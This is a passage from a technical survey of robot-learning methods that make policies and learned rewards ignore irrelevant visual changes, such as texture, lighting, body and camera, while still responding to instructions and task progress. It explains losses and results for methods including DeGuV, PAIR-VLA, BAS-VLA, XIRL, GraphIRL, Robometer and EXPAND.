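A network can instead learn the mask from the reward. In *DeGuV* (Pham, Chi and colleagues, 2025), a small network takes a depth image, which records the distance to each point, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Multiplying the colour image by these numbers blacks out some pixels entirely. The critic's loss trains the masking network, so the mask should keep pixels that help to predict reward. Recolouring the scene or changing the light barely changes the depth image, so the mask stays stable under augmentation.

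Pham and colleagues trained simulated arms on four tasks and tested them with new textures, colours and brightness. On average, DeGuV kept 82.5 percent of its training return in the altered scenes, compared with 55.9 percent for the next best method and 43.1 percent for SVEA. On the most altered version of a block-lifting task, DeGuV's return was 227, while no other method got above 24. In an example from that task, the mask left only 16 percent of the image visible. They also ran the policy on a real arm without further training. The masks resembled those from simulation, but Pham and colleagues give no success rate.

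DeGuV applies its mask during deployment as well as training, whereas TLDA edits only training images. If the mask covers the laptop, the policy cannot detect it, just as with a fixed crop. Because the mask is based on depth, it cannot treat a red ball differently from a blue one of the same size, although their colours stay visible if it keeps them. A sheet of paper or a thin film of spilled coffee barely shows up in a depth image, so the mask has little information for singling it out.

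#### Splitting the embedding in two

Wang and colleagues' method, T2RD, leaves the picture whole and divides the embedding. The encoder turns an observation into a vector z, which a further layer splits into a part μ, meant to hold what the task needs, and a part ε, meant to hold the rest. Only μ goes to the actor and critic. With a prime marking the altered image, three losses shape the split:

L_consistency = ‖μ′ − μ‖²

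L_reconstruction = ‖z − R(μ′,ε)‖²

L_dynamics = ‖P(μ′,a) − μ_next‖²

The consistency loss pushes out of μ anything that the augmentation changes. The reconstruction loss requires a network R to rebuild the original embedding from the altered image's μ′ and the original image's ε, so ε has to hold whatever μ loses. The last loss trains a network P to predict the next step's μ from the current μ and the action, which favours features that help predict how the scene will change.

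T2RD had the best score in 9 of 15 tests on the DeepMind Control Suite. Much of this depended on its augmentation, which applied either random convolution or an overlay to each batch with equal probability. In the finger-spin task with the harder video backgrounds, T2RD scored 227 with convolution alone, 464 with overlays alone and 833 with the mixture. The mixture also raised SVEA's score on that task from 335 to 650.

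The augmentation therefore largely determines what counts as irrelevant. Random convolution changes colours, so the consistency loss moves colour into ε, where the policy cannot use it. The critic's loss also trains the encoder and can move colour back into the part the policy uses if the reward depends on it, leading to a compromise like the one described earlier for the colour penalty. The dynamics loss offers little protection, because a mug's colour stays the same from one step to the next whatever the robot does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in navigation that relies on ground texture, the model might treat crucial information as irrelevant.

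### Training the policy to ignore one change and respond to another

The methods described so far try to make the agent ignore irrelevant changes, and rely on the reward to make it respond to everything else. *What to Ignore, What to React* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes PAIR-VLA, which trains both behaviours explicitly. It fine-tunes a vision-language-action model with PPO in a simulator and creates two altered images for every observation.

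The first is the task-preserving image. The simulator labels every pixel with the object it belongs to, so the program can cut out the robot, the target object and the plate that the target should go on. It pastes them onto a picture of an empty table, chosen at random from a set rendered in advance:

o_keep = m⊙o + (1 − m)⊙o_background,

where the mask m is 1 on the pixels of those three things and 0 elsewhere. This removes the other objects and changes the table's texture.

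The second is the task-altering image. The program moves the target object by a random distance, rotates it by a randomly chosen angle and renders the scene again. The object is the same, but the robot should usually reach for it differently.

#### The two added losses

The invariance loss penalises the policy for acting differently on the task-preserving image:

L_inv = KL[π(·|o,l) ‖ π(·|o_keep,l)],

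where l is the instruction. The sensitivity loss rewards the policy for acting differently on the task-altering image, up to a limit c:

L_sens = −min(c, KL[π(·|o,l) ‖ π(·|o_alter,l)]).

Training minimises the sum

L = L_PPO + αL_inv + βL_sens.

For the model OpenVLA, the researchers set α = 1, β = 0.2 and c = 0.8. If the divergence between the responses to the original and task-altering images is 0.3, the sensitivity loss is −0.3, and training can lower it by making the two responses more different. Once the divergence reaches 0.8, the loss stays at −0.8 and no longer changes the policy. Without this limit, training could lower the loss indefinitely by making the policy's actions ever more extreme. In both losses, the program holds the response to the altered image fixed while it calculates the update.

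Like DrAC, PAIR-VLA exposes the actor to altered images only through the added losses, so PPO's ratio stays intact. Its success suggests that replacing the actor's images outright caused the collapse that led Grooten and Vanschoren to recommend augmenting only the critic's images, although the two studies used different simulators and alterations.

#### What each loss contributed

The robot had to pick up a named object and put it on the plate. Training scenes used 16 kinds of object and 16 tabletop textures, with one distracting object and fixed lighting. The tests introduced new textures, new lighting, target positions outside the training area, or two to eight distracting objects, half from new categories. The table gives success rates in percent for π0.5, averaged over three training runs.

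| Training | New texture | New lighting | New target position | More clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| PPO with invariance loss | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| PPO with sensitivity loss | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| PPO with both | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

The full method gained 16.62 points over PPO on average. OpenVLA started higher and gained 9.10 points, from 77.9 to 87.0 percent. The full method also learned faster, reaching 90 percent success in a familiar setting within 80 training steps, while PPO needed about 240.

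The invariance loss alone produced about three quarters of the gain for π0.5. It helped most under new lighting, which neither the training scenes nor the altered images had varied. The sensitivity loss alone lowered success with new target positions by three points. That drop could be chance with 128 trials per training run, but one would expect an improvement, since this loss trains on moved targets. Even when combined with the invariance loss, the sensitivity loss added only 1.5 points for new positions, compared with about 7 each for textures and lighting.

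One reason may be that the reward already trains the policy to respond to the target's position, because a robot that reaches for the wrong place gets no reward. Another is that any difference in the actions lowers the sensitivity loss, even a wrong one. If the target moves to the right, reaching further to the left lowers this loss as much as reaching to the right, and only the PPO term favours the correct movement.

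The researchers also tried a version for camera angles, in which the task-preserving image shows the same scene from another viewpoint. Training covered rotations of up to 20 degrees. Within that range, the method did no better than PPO, succeeding in about 70 percent of trials. At 28 degrees, it succeeded in 32.9 percent of trials, compared with 20.6 percent for PPO.

#### The designer still sorts the changes

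Peng and colleagues decided which changes matter in PAIR-VLA; the method does not discover this itself. They put the robot, the target and the plate in the mask and treated everything else on the table as background. That suits a task in which the other objects are only distractors. On the desk with the laptop, the same rule would paste the mug and the arm onto an empty desk, and the invariance loss would penalise the policy for detouring in one image and going straight in the other. Even in the original task, a tall object between the gripper and the target should change the arm's path.

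The task-altering set can contain mistakes too. Turning a round can on the spot doesn't require a new grasp, so if the random shift is small, the sensitivity loss pushes the policy to change an action that was already right, though the limit c keeps this effect small.

All the experiments took place in simulation, where the object labels are exact. On real images, a segmentation model would have to find the objects, and the researchers have not measured how much its errors would reduce performance. Better segmentation would make the mask's outlines more accurate, but someone would still have to choose which objects the mask includes. People can mark the relevant regions themselves, but this takes time.

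Benchmark designers also decide which changes a robot should ignore and which it should act on. *CounterAlign* (2026) tests robots on LIBERO-PRO, which changes objects' appearance or position, rewords the instruction, or replaces the task. A robot scores well there if it completes the task despite a change in an object's appearance, even if its owner would care about that change.

### Robots that ignore a changed instruction

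An edited instruction is one of the clearest examples of a change that a robot should act on, but vision-language-action models often fail to respond to it. *Beyond Appearance Shifts* (Liu, You et al., 2026) tested a π0.5 model that could already follow instructions such as "put the milk in the basket" by asking for a different object in the same scene, such as the orange juice. Across 800 trials with four such swaps, the model completed the old task 89.0 percent of the time and the new one 2.3 percent.

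*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with a separate set of 50 tasks. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2 percent of trials, and in 60.9 percent it completed the task it had been trained on in that scene. On the ordinary LIBERO benchmark, it succeeded 51.7 percent of the time with no instruction. In most of those scenes the layout alone reveals the task, so the models have little need to use the instruction. When the researchers removed the trained task's object from the table, average success on the requested tasks across three models rose from 20 to 40 percent.

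This invariance came from training data that paired each scene with only a few tasks, not from a designer's choice. The viewpoint shortcut that Xing and colleagues deliberately produced arose in a similar way. Varying colours and lighting would not correct the invariance, because the policy could still identify the task from the layout.

#### Correcting the actions of a frozen model

Liu and colleagues' method, BAS-VLA, leaves the model's weights frozen and adds a small network r that adjusts its output. If a₀ is the model's action and z(x) is a vector representing the instruction x, the robot carries out

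a = a₀ + λr(a₀, z(x)),

where λ sets the size of the correction. They call this task-semantic action calibration. The network trains on sets of three instructions for the same scene: the original, a rewording with the same meaning, and one that asks for something else. The first two should both produce the recorded action. For the third, a separation loss requires

‖a_changed − a_original‖ ≥ ‖a_reworded − a_original‖ + m,

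where m is a chosen margin. If the rewording moves the action by 0.1 and the margin is 0.5, the changed instruction has to move it by at least 0.6.

The next table gives the outcomes in percent. The random correction has the same size as the learned one.

| Edit to the instruction | Policy | New task done | Old task done | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four object swaps | Frozen model | 2.3 | 89.0 | 8.8 |
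| Four object swaps | With random correction | 1.5 | 88.5 | 10.0 |
| Four object swaps | With BAS-VLA | 68.5 | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Butter to cream cheese | With BAS-VLA | 26.5 | 56.5 | 17.0 |

BAS-VLA eliminated the old behaviour in the four swaps, but the robot failed to complete the new task in almost a third of the trials. Abandoning the old task is easier than finding the new target, and a test that counted only old-task success would have given the method a perfect score. Butter and cream cheese look alike in the simulator, which is probably why the robot kept reaching for the butter.

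The separation loss, like the sensitivity loss in PAIR-VLA, specifies how far the action should move but not in which direction. None of the losses includes a recorded action for the changed instruction. Yet the learned correction must carry some information about the new target, because the random correction achieved nothing. The losses alone do not explain where that information comes from. Perhaps the frozen model's action already shifts slightly towards the new object and the added network enlarges the shift.

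Fang and colleagues built a method on that idea. They compute one action with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

The method multiplies the difference an instruction makes to the model's action by ω. If the model would move the gripper 10 centimetres to the left without the instruction and 8 with it, setting ω = 2 gives a movement of 6 centimetres. Using a separately trained model for the action without an instruction, the method raised π0.5's success on the requested tasks from 13.2 to 21.7 percent and cut its success on the old tasks from 60.9 to 36.2 percent. The method changes nothing if the instruction has no effect on the action.

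#### Destinations, positions and real robots

Liu and colleagues also edited other parts of the instruction. When they changed the destination, for example from the back compartment of a desk caddy to the front one, the robot using BAS-VLA completed the new task in 56 percent of 400 trials. The rate was 42 percent when they changed the spatial relation, for example from "to the left of the plate" to "behind the plate", and 32 percent when they changed the order of two steps. They give no matching figures for the frozen model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

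In a direct comparison on a real robot arm, with 320 trials per method, the correction raised success on the new instruction from 15.9 to 51.9 percent. The trials included changes to the target block, the fruit, the container or the position. The correction added about 50 milliseconds to each group of actions.

For changes in appearance, BAS-VLA has a separate, optional component that uses the instruction to find the arm, the target and the container, mutes the rest of the image, and runs the frozen model a second time. It blends the actions from the two runs if the scene's appearance seems to have changed but its meaning has not. On one task with a restyled scene, success rose from 42 to 70 percent, but across all ten tasks in that suite it rose only from 94.0 to 96.4 percent. When the researchers gave it masks that missed the target or covered random areas, success fell by 18.5 points.

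Using both components together made the robot less responsive to new instructions. After the swap from milk to orange juice, it went back to completing the old task in 8 of 200 trials, compared with none when it used the correction alone.

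## Rewards from human videos that ignore body and camera

Videos of people doing household tasks are far more abundant than recordings of robots. They contain no robot actions to copy, but designers can use them to train a reward model that scores how far a task has progressed. The robot then learns its own movements from this reward by reinforcement learning. Image augmentation can recolour a gripper but can't turn it into a hand, so designers need another way to make the reward independent of whether a person or a robot performs the task.

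A reward learned from human videos has to be invariant to the embodiment (the body that performs the task) and to the camera's position. The human video might show two hands close up from a head-mounted camera, while the robot has a metal gripper and a camera on a stand. If the reward compared the images directly, the robot would score badly even when it performed the task correctly, much as Żołna and colleagues' discriminator penalised an agent whose gripper was darker than the expert's.

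The designer imposes the invariance by choosing which frames count as the same. Training gives those frames similar embeddings or scores, so the network learns to ignore whatever differs between them. The main methods pair frames from the same moment, the same stage of the task, or the same relative position in their videos.

### Frames from the same moment

Sermanet and colleagues introduced time-contrastive networks in 2017. Two cameras film the same event from different positions. For each training example, the program takes a frame a from one camera, the frame p that the other camera recorded at the same moment, and a frame n that the first camera recorded at a different moment. The encoder φ learns to reduce

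max(0, ‖φ(a) − φ(p)‖² − ‖φ(a) − φ(n)‖² + m),

where m is a chosen margin. The loss reaches zero when a is closer to p than to n by at least m. Frames a and n share a viewpoint and a background, and a and p do not, so the encoder can succeed only by representing what changes over time, such as whether the hand has reached the mug.

This pairing makes the embedding invariant to the camera but does not directly compare different bodies. The original method also rewards the robot for matching a demonstration at each time step. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) criticise this in *XIRL* because different bodies work at different speeds. They filmed nine kinds of manipulator moving five pens into one cup and then into a second. A bare hand took 10.8 seconds on average and a pair of quick-grip clamps took 38.1, so after ten seconds the hand has almost finished while the clamps are about a quarter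 of the way through.

### Frames from the same stage of the task

XIRL, short for cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning, pairs frames by progress instead. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour.) It relies on temporal cycle-consistency, which Dwibedi and colleagues introduced in 2019 for aligning videos. Let the embeddings of two videos of the same task be u₁, u₂, … and v₁, v₂, …. Training repeats four steps:

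1. Pick frame t of the first video.
2. Find its approximate match in the second video, ṽ = Σₖ αₖvₖ, where the weight αₖ is proportional to exp(−‖u_t − vₖ‖²) and the weights add up to 1.
3. Go back to the first video and compute the expected frame number μ = Σₖ βₖk, where βₖ is proportional to exp(−‖ṽ − uₖ‖²) and these weights also add up to 1.
4. Adjust the encoder to reduce (μ − t)².

The loss is small when the round trip ends at the frame where it began. Nobody has to label matching frames or record which body appears in which video.

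Suppose a video of a hand has three frames (reach, grasp and place) with embeddings 0, 2 and 4. A slower gripper's video has four frames, with embeddings 0, 1, 2 and 4. The match for the hand's second frame in the gripper's video is about 1.74. The hand frame closest to this is the second, so μ is about 1.96 and the loss is about 0.002.

Suppose the encoder also responds to the gripper's metal surface, which adds 7 to each embedding in the gripper video, making them 7, 8, 9 and 11. Every hand frame then matches the gripper's first frame, which is closest to the third hand frame. A round trip from the first hand frame ends at frame 3 instead of frame 1, for a loss of 4, and a round trip from the second has a loss of 1. Training therefore pushes the encoder to remove the extra 7.

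The formula lets the encoder keep information about the body. If the encoder represents the body along a separate axis from progress, every squared distance between the two videos grows by the same amount, so the weights and the loss stay the same. The embedding can then still show which body is in the picture, although the body does not affect the alignment.

#### From alignment to reward

After training, Zakka and colleagues freeze the encoder and define the reward for a state s as

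r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖²/κ,

where g is the mean embedding of the final frames of all the videos. The constant κ keeps the reward in a convenient range, and they set it to the average distance between the first frames and g. In the example g is 4. With κ = 16, the reward is −1 at the start, −0.25 when the hand grasps the object and 0 at the end. The robot can take as long as it needs, because the reward depends on the distance to the goal and not on a timetable. If a separate axis records the body, it only adds a constant penalty for that body, which does not change which of its states score highest.

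Zakka and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent sweeps three blocks into a goal zone. The agent could be a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper with two movable arms, and each body had 1,000 successful demonstrations. They trained the encoder on three bodies and used its reward to teach the fourth, holding out each body in turn. XIRL generalized to the new body significantly better than a version of time-contrastive networks, a classifier trained to recognise final frames, and an earlier method for matching bodies. Agents also learned at least as fast with XIRL's reward as with the simulator's own. The simulator's reward changes only when a block enters or leaves the zone, while XIRL's also gives feedback in between.

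A reward trained on real videos of people also helped a simulated Sawyer arm learn to push an object. The arm learned faster than with an earlier method that required people to match frames by hand. Zakka and colleagues had not yet trained a policy on a real robot. Every image in the sweeping task came from the same overhead camera, so the task tested invariance to the body but not to the viewpoint.

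XIRL also augments images while training the encoder. It crops, recolours and sometimes blurs the frames, choosing the random changes once per video. The two videos in a round trip therefore usually differ in colour and framing as well as in body, and the encoder still has to align them.

### Replacing the image with boxes

Augmentation did not make XIRL robust to large changes in appearance. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) found in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* that XIRL's reward degraded substantially when the videos looked different from the robot's surroundings. Their method, GraphIRL, uses an off-the-shelf detector to draw a box around each object and around the hand or gripper. The encoder receives only the corners of these boxes and the distances between their centres, instead of pixels. A small network computes how each box relates to every other,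 and the alignment loss and the reward are the same as in XIRL.

In the sweeping task, the researchers trained the rewards in ordinary scenes and the agents, again with a new body, in scenes with random colours and textures. With GraphIRL, the long stick succeeded 99 percent of the time and the gripper 58 percent. With XIRL, the long stick succeeded 56 percent of the time and the gripper 35 percent.

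They then learned rewards from 162 to 256 videos of people per task and used these rewards to train a simulated xArm. The resulting policies ran on a real arm without further training, for 15 trials per method. The table gives success rates on the real arm in percent.

| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube to a goal | 27 | 47 | 60 |
| Reach a target | 26 | 93 | 86 |
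| Put a peg in a box | 6 | 60 | 53 |

With so few trials, the differences between GraphIRL and the hand-written rewards could be chance, but GraphIRL's advantage over XIRL on reaching and the peg task is too large to be chance. The number of demonstrations was not the main constraint. In simulation, GraphIRL succeeded at pushing 67 percent of the time with 49 videos and 80 percent with the full set of 198.

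The boxes make the reward invariant to colour and texture by construction, but they also remove everything else inside the outline. A full mug and an empty one have the same box, as do a ceramic mug and a glass one. If the detector does not recognise laptops, they are missing from the reward.

### Videos of the same task

DVD, which Annie Chen, Suraj Nair and Chelsea Finn introduced in 2021, pairs whole videos instead of frames. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how DVD trains a network on many human videos and a small amount of robot data to judge whether two videos show the same task. The robot uses that judgement as its reward when planning. It predicts the video its camera would record for different action sequences and prefers those whose video best matches a human demonstration.

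Here the task label determines which differences to ignore. Two videos labelled "closing a drawer" count as the same whether the drawer glides shut or slams. Frame alignment also requires the encoder to match stages across videos, which depends on every video having the same stages.

### When some of the videos show failures

When people film themselves doing a task, they drop things, give up and start again. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested XIRL on videos that include such attempts. They made the actions of trained agents for the four bodies in the sweeping task increasingly random, which produced 600 recordings per body, with equal numbers for each count of blocks that reached the zone. They trained the rewards on 200 recordings from each of three bodies, then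 used those rewards to train the medium stick.

When XIRL was trained on successful videos, it produced agents that quickly pushed all three blocks into the zone and even outperformed agents trained on the true reward. Agents from the version trained on the mixed videos could not get a single block close to the zone. Mattson and colleagues gave this version correct examples of finished states for computing g, so the failure came from the encoder, not the goal.

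The alignment loss explains why. To the earlier example of the hand's video, with embeddings 0, 2 and 4, we can add a video of a gripper that moves around without picking anything up. An accurate encoder would place all the gripper's frames near 0, because the task never progresses. A round trip from the hand's final frame would then end near frame 1 instead of frame 3, for a loss of about 4. The encoder can reduce this loss by spreading the failed video's frames out to 0, 2 and 4 as well, which gives its final frame the same embedding as a success. In the experiment, the learned reward did rise sharply at the end of a failed recording.

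#### Adding human judgements

Mattson and colleagues compared several ways of using judgements about quality to prevent this. A program that applied the true reward made all the judgements, so they contained no human errors.

The simplest variant drops the alignment and fits a reward directly to 5,000 preferences between pairs of videos, with some pairs showing two different bodies. Another keeps XIRL but sorts the videos into 18 groups by quality, which takes about 600 ratings, and aligns videos only within a group. Failures are then aligned with other failures, so training doesn't push their endings towards those of successes. A third learns the embedding from rankings of three videos, using a simpler distance than earlier triplet-based work on visual alignment. Its training used 128,000 triplets, including repeats. The comparison also included a classifier that learned to tell finished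 states from other frames.

Kendall's tau measures how well the learned reward ranks 400 unseen recordings of the medium stick. It is 1 if the ranking agrees perfectly with the true reward and −1 if it is exactly reversed.

| Reward | Quality judgements | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order (percent) | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | None, but every video must succeed | 0.78 | 84 | Best |
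| XIRL, mixed videos | None | 0.61 | 75 | Collapsed |
| Finished-state classifier | None | 0.61 | 76 | Poor |
| Pairwise preferences | 5,000 comparisons | 0.80 | 85 | Good |
| XIRL in quality groups | About 600 ratings | 0.52 | 71 | Nearly as good as with preferences |
| Triplets | 128,000 rankings of three | 0.44 | 67 | Poor |

The grouped version needed the fewest judgements of the successful variants, about an eighth as many as the preference version. Neither version matched XIRL trained only on successes. The preference-trained agents tended to push as many blocks as they could in a single sweep, because their reward gave little further incentive once two blocks were in.

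Making the reward invariant to the body was easier than keeping it sensitive to the difference between success and failure, which XIRL had also learned to ignore. The preference-based reward had a tau of 0.80 on the unseen medium stick and 0.79 to 0.81 on the bodies used in training.

#### Why the better-ranked reward gave the worse policy

XIRL trained on mixed videos ranked recordings better than the grouped version did, with a tau of 0.61 against 0.52, but its policy was far worse. Mattson and colleagues point out that a reward can correlate strongly with the true one and still be wrong in a small but critical set of states. Suppose a reward ranks all 400 recordings correctly except one of the agent sitting in a corner, which it scores highest. That recording appears in only 399 of the 79,800 pairs, so accuracy falls by at most half a percent. But the agent learns to sit in the corner,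 because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest. A reward that ranks mediocre recordings badly can still train a good agent if it gives the best behavior the highest scores.

*RoboReward* reports the opposite pattern, with more accurate reward models producing better policies in three simulated tasks (a correlation of 0.83). It compared an untrained vision-language model with versions of it at different stages of the same training, each of which gave one score at the end of an episode. Mattson and colleagues compared methods with different losses, whose rewards guide the agent at every step. Accuracy is probably a reasonable guide to whether one model is improving but a poor one for choosing between kinds of reward. Tien and colleagues' results are another reason not to rely on accuracy alone.

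### Reward models for many robots

XIRL needs a new encoder for each task. Since 2025, researchers have trained video reward models that take the task as a written instruction and are intended to work for many robots. Most still require the designer to decide which frames count as the same, usually those at the same fraction of the way through their videos. *Large Reward Models* (2026), for example, takes 11 evenly spaced frames from each video and labels them from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its 24 sources are 20 sets of real robot recordings, two of human hands and two of simulated robots. A frame halfway through any video is labeled 0.5, whatever body it shows.

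This handles differences in overall speed but assumes that progress is steady. A five-fingered hand may spend half its video gathering the pens and then move them all at once, while tweezers move one pen at a time. Halfway through, the tweezers may have moved half the pens and the hand none. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumption of steady progress among the field's main limitations.

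#### ReWiND

Elapsed time also gives no information about failure. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates examples of failure by rewinding successful videos. It might play the first 60 frames of a 100-frame video and then rewind 20, so the label rises to 0.6 and falls back to 0.4. In the rewound part, a robot that lifted a cup appears to put it down or drop it. Videos paired with the wrong instruction get a label of 0 throughout.

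ReWiND's main tests used new tasks but not new robots. Its reward had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true order of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 unseen simulated tasks. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning raised average success across five tasks from 12 to 68 percent. But the reward model had trained on about five demonstrations of each of its training tasks in the robot's own surroundings. Without such demonstrations in the simulation, the rank correlation dropped to 0.18, even though the model still trained on about 356,000 recordings of other robots. The reward model also scored a successful dish-scrubbing video badly. The researchers suspect that this was because the sponge was hidden, the camera angle was poor and the larger dataset had no two-armed robots.

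#### RoboReward

The *RoboReward* benchmark covers 14 types of embodiment and both external and first-person cameras, though its test robots may also appear in the training data. Errors still varied widely. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 8-billion-parameter model was off by 0.67 points on average but by 1.39 on one two-armed robot. GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 across the datasets the paper singles out.

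The 8-billion-parameter model also trained a real WidowX arm, with 20 trials per task. Its success rate rose from 5 to 50 percent at moving a toy monkey and from 10 to 80 percent at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, the arm reached 75 percent with the monkey and 90 percent with the drawer.

#### Robometer

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests new bodies and cameras more directly. It trains a model on more than a million recordings from 21 robot embodiments and from people. The model learns to predict progress and to pick which of two videos better completes the instruction. The comparisons let it learn from failed attempts without anyone having to decide how far each one got. The program has a record of which attempt failed, so it can label the comparison automatically.

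The test set contains 976 recordings from three institutions, filmed from varied camera angles. It covers six embodiments, including human hands, and three of the six were absent from training. Robometer ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts with a Kendall's tau of 0.64, compared with 0.47 and 0.50 for the two RoboReward models. An enlarged version of ReWiND's network trained on Robometer's data scored only 0.01, so Robometer's pretrained vision-language model appears essential. These scores combine new bodies, cameras and scenes and include three familiar embodiments, so they do not measure how much a new body alone lowers performance.

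Robometer's results are also relevant to XIRL's collapse. Trained on progress alone, the model produced scores that had a 0.93 correlation with time in successful videos, but its tau for ranking attempts was only 0.31. Adding comparisons raised tau to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The correlation with time barely changed, so a test that used only successful videos would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

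The better ranking also helped on a real robot. With Robometer's reward, a robot arm running π0 improved from 20 to 85 percent on a one-stage task, compared with 55 percent for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it improved from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object.

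Newer models define progress in ways that depend less on elapsed time. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, ProcVLM estimates progress from the stages of a procedure and the remaining actions. RynnValue still learns from timestamps but predicts how far away the goal is. These models train on mixed sources, so their performance does not show how much a robot can learn from human video alone.

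### What ignoring the body can leave out

Human videos contain little information about grip force, even before training begins. A paper cup held gently looks much like one held almost hard enough to crush it, and Wang and colleagues note that video cannot fully determine forces or contact. Human fingertips can turn pale under pressure, but metal grippers lack such visible clues. Training an encoder to align human and robot bodies encourages it to discard these clues along with the rest of the hand's appearance. In their survey, Zhang and Wu also warn that models that sample only a few frames can miss an unstable grasp or an early loss of contact, and they recommend adding force and touch sensors.

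Reach also depends on the body, but leaving it out of the reward does less harm. A reward based on human videos may give a robot with a short arm a high score for stretching towards a mug it cannot reach, when it should first drive round the table. This wastes training time, but the robot never gets the full reward, so the engineer can tell that something is wrong.

An arm that passes too close to a person can still get the full reward. XIRL deliberately lets each body find its own route, so the reward may not reflect what the body passes on the way. Bodies that do the same task also take up different space. In Zakka and colleagues' sweeping task, the gripper covered much more of the area than the long stick did.

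Suppose people in the training videos put a mug of coffee down beside a seated colleague and keep their arms 40 centimetres from the colleague's face. A robot puts the mug in the same place, but its elbow swings out to within 5 centimetres of the face. The mug goes through the same stages in both cases, so a reward that is fully invariant to the body gives the robot and the people the same score. Invariance to the camera can also hide the problem. If the gap between elbow and face is visible from the side but not from the front, an encoder that has to give both views the same embedding cannot represent the gap.

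A collision may lower the score if it interrupts the task. With Robometer's reward, π0 learned to avoid some of its earlier collisions. But XIRL gave partial reward to a simulated arm that hit a drawer instead of opening it, because the arm had moved in the right direction. A near miss doesn't interrupt the task, so a reward for progress alone provides no basis for penalising it. The experiments on these reward models measured progress, ranking and task success, but not how close the robot came to a person.

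## Asking people which differences matter

A person who saw the robot's elbow pass 5 centimetres from a colleague's face would object, but a reward can reflect that objection only if someone collects it. Researchers have tried several kinds of question, and each kind limits what a network can learn from the answers. For example, a person can draw a box on an image to mark a relevant place, but the box can't show that the tilt of a cup matters.

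### Marking the relevant parts of the image

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, asked trainers to box whatever mattered to a decision. Their method, EXPAND, adds human advice to an agent that learns Q-values from a game's own reward. Every few episodes, a trainer watches a recording of the agent, judges some of its actions good or bad, and boxes the relevant objects. The program then blurs everything outside the boxes:

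f(o) = M⊙o + (1 − M)⊙G(o),

where M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere, and G is a Gaussian blur. TLDA combines images in the same way, but a person can box a relevant object even while the policy still ignores it.

Two losses use this information. When the trainer called an action good, the first loss is the gap between its Q-value and that of the agent's current highest-ranked action. When the trainer called an action bad and the agent ranks it highest, the loss pushes its Q-value below that of the next best action. The program applies this loss to the original image and to five blurred versions. The second loss penalises any difference between Q(o,a) and Q(f(o),a), averaged over all actions and blurred versions. This turns the condition for a safe transformation into a penalty, with the trainer's boxes determining what the transformation may alter.

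In most of the tests, a program replaced the human trainer, using previously trained agents to judge actions as good or bad and hand-coded rules to draw the boxes. EXPAND learned a nearly optimal policy in Pong and in a simple taxi game with about 35 percent fewer samples than methods that used only the judgements. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, adding the boxes worked no better than using the judgements alone.

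The gain depended on the boxes. When Guan and colleagues blurred or cropped the judged images without using the boxes, the agents did not improve, and in some games they got worse. This result is compatible with the success of random crops in DrQ and RAD, because here the program altered only the few images that the trainer had judged. The way the boxes were used in training also mattered, since a method that trained the network's attention map to match them failed to produce a usable policy in any of the five games.

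Three graduate students trained agents in Enduro, a racing game, for up to 30 minutes per run. An object detector boxed and tracked the cars and lanes in advance, so the students mostly had to deselect the irrelevant ones. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements when they had to provide boxes and 2,405 when they did not, so the boxes slowed them by only about 16 percent. The agents that used boxes did significantly better for the same amount of human time. The test was small, and household objects are harder to detect than cars in an old video game.

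Answering with a box has two weaknesses. The box marks everything about an object as relevant, so boxing a mug cannot teach the agent to ignore the mug's colour. It also makes everything outside it nuisance variation by default. If a trainer leaves the laptop unboxed in a clip where the arm stays well away from it, the second loss pushes the agent's Q-values for those images not to depend on the laptop.

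#### A model in place of the trainer

Marking images by hand is slow. Eye trackers can record where people look while they perform a task, but they need special equipment and miss what people notice out of the corner of the eye. Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, had a vision-language model do the marking instead. The model first looks through sample frames of a demonstration, summarises the task and lists the objects. A detector tracks those objects, and whenever one enters or leaves the scene, the model picks the ones that matter for the action the expert is taking. The program builds a map g that is close to 1 around the chosen objects and falls towards 0 elsewhere, and adds a penalty to the ordinary imitation loss:

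L = L_imitation + λ‖(1 − g)⊙ψ²‖,

where ψ is the network's last layer of image features. The penalty grows when the network responds strongly to anything outside the marked regions.

In a driving simulator, the method raised the score from 47.8 to 62.4 on familiar routes and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new ones. It also scored about two points higher than the best method trained on human gaze, but that lead is smaller than the standard errors, so the model probably did about as well as human gaze. On a real arm with irrelevant objects in the background, the method lifted a carrot in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 1 of 10 for plain imitation.

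The model updates its selection only when the set of visible objects changes. Gong and colleagues point out that it could therefore miss a pedestrian who was already in view and then steps onto a crossing. It also infers what matters from the demonstration and general knowledge, without input from the person the robot will serve.

### Asking which behaviours are alike

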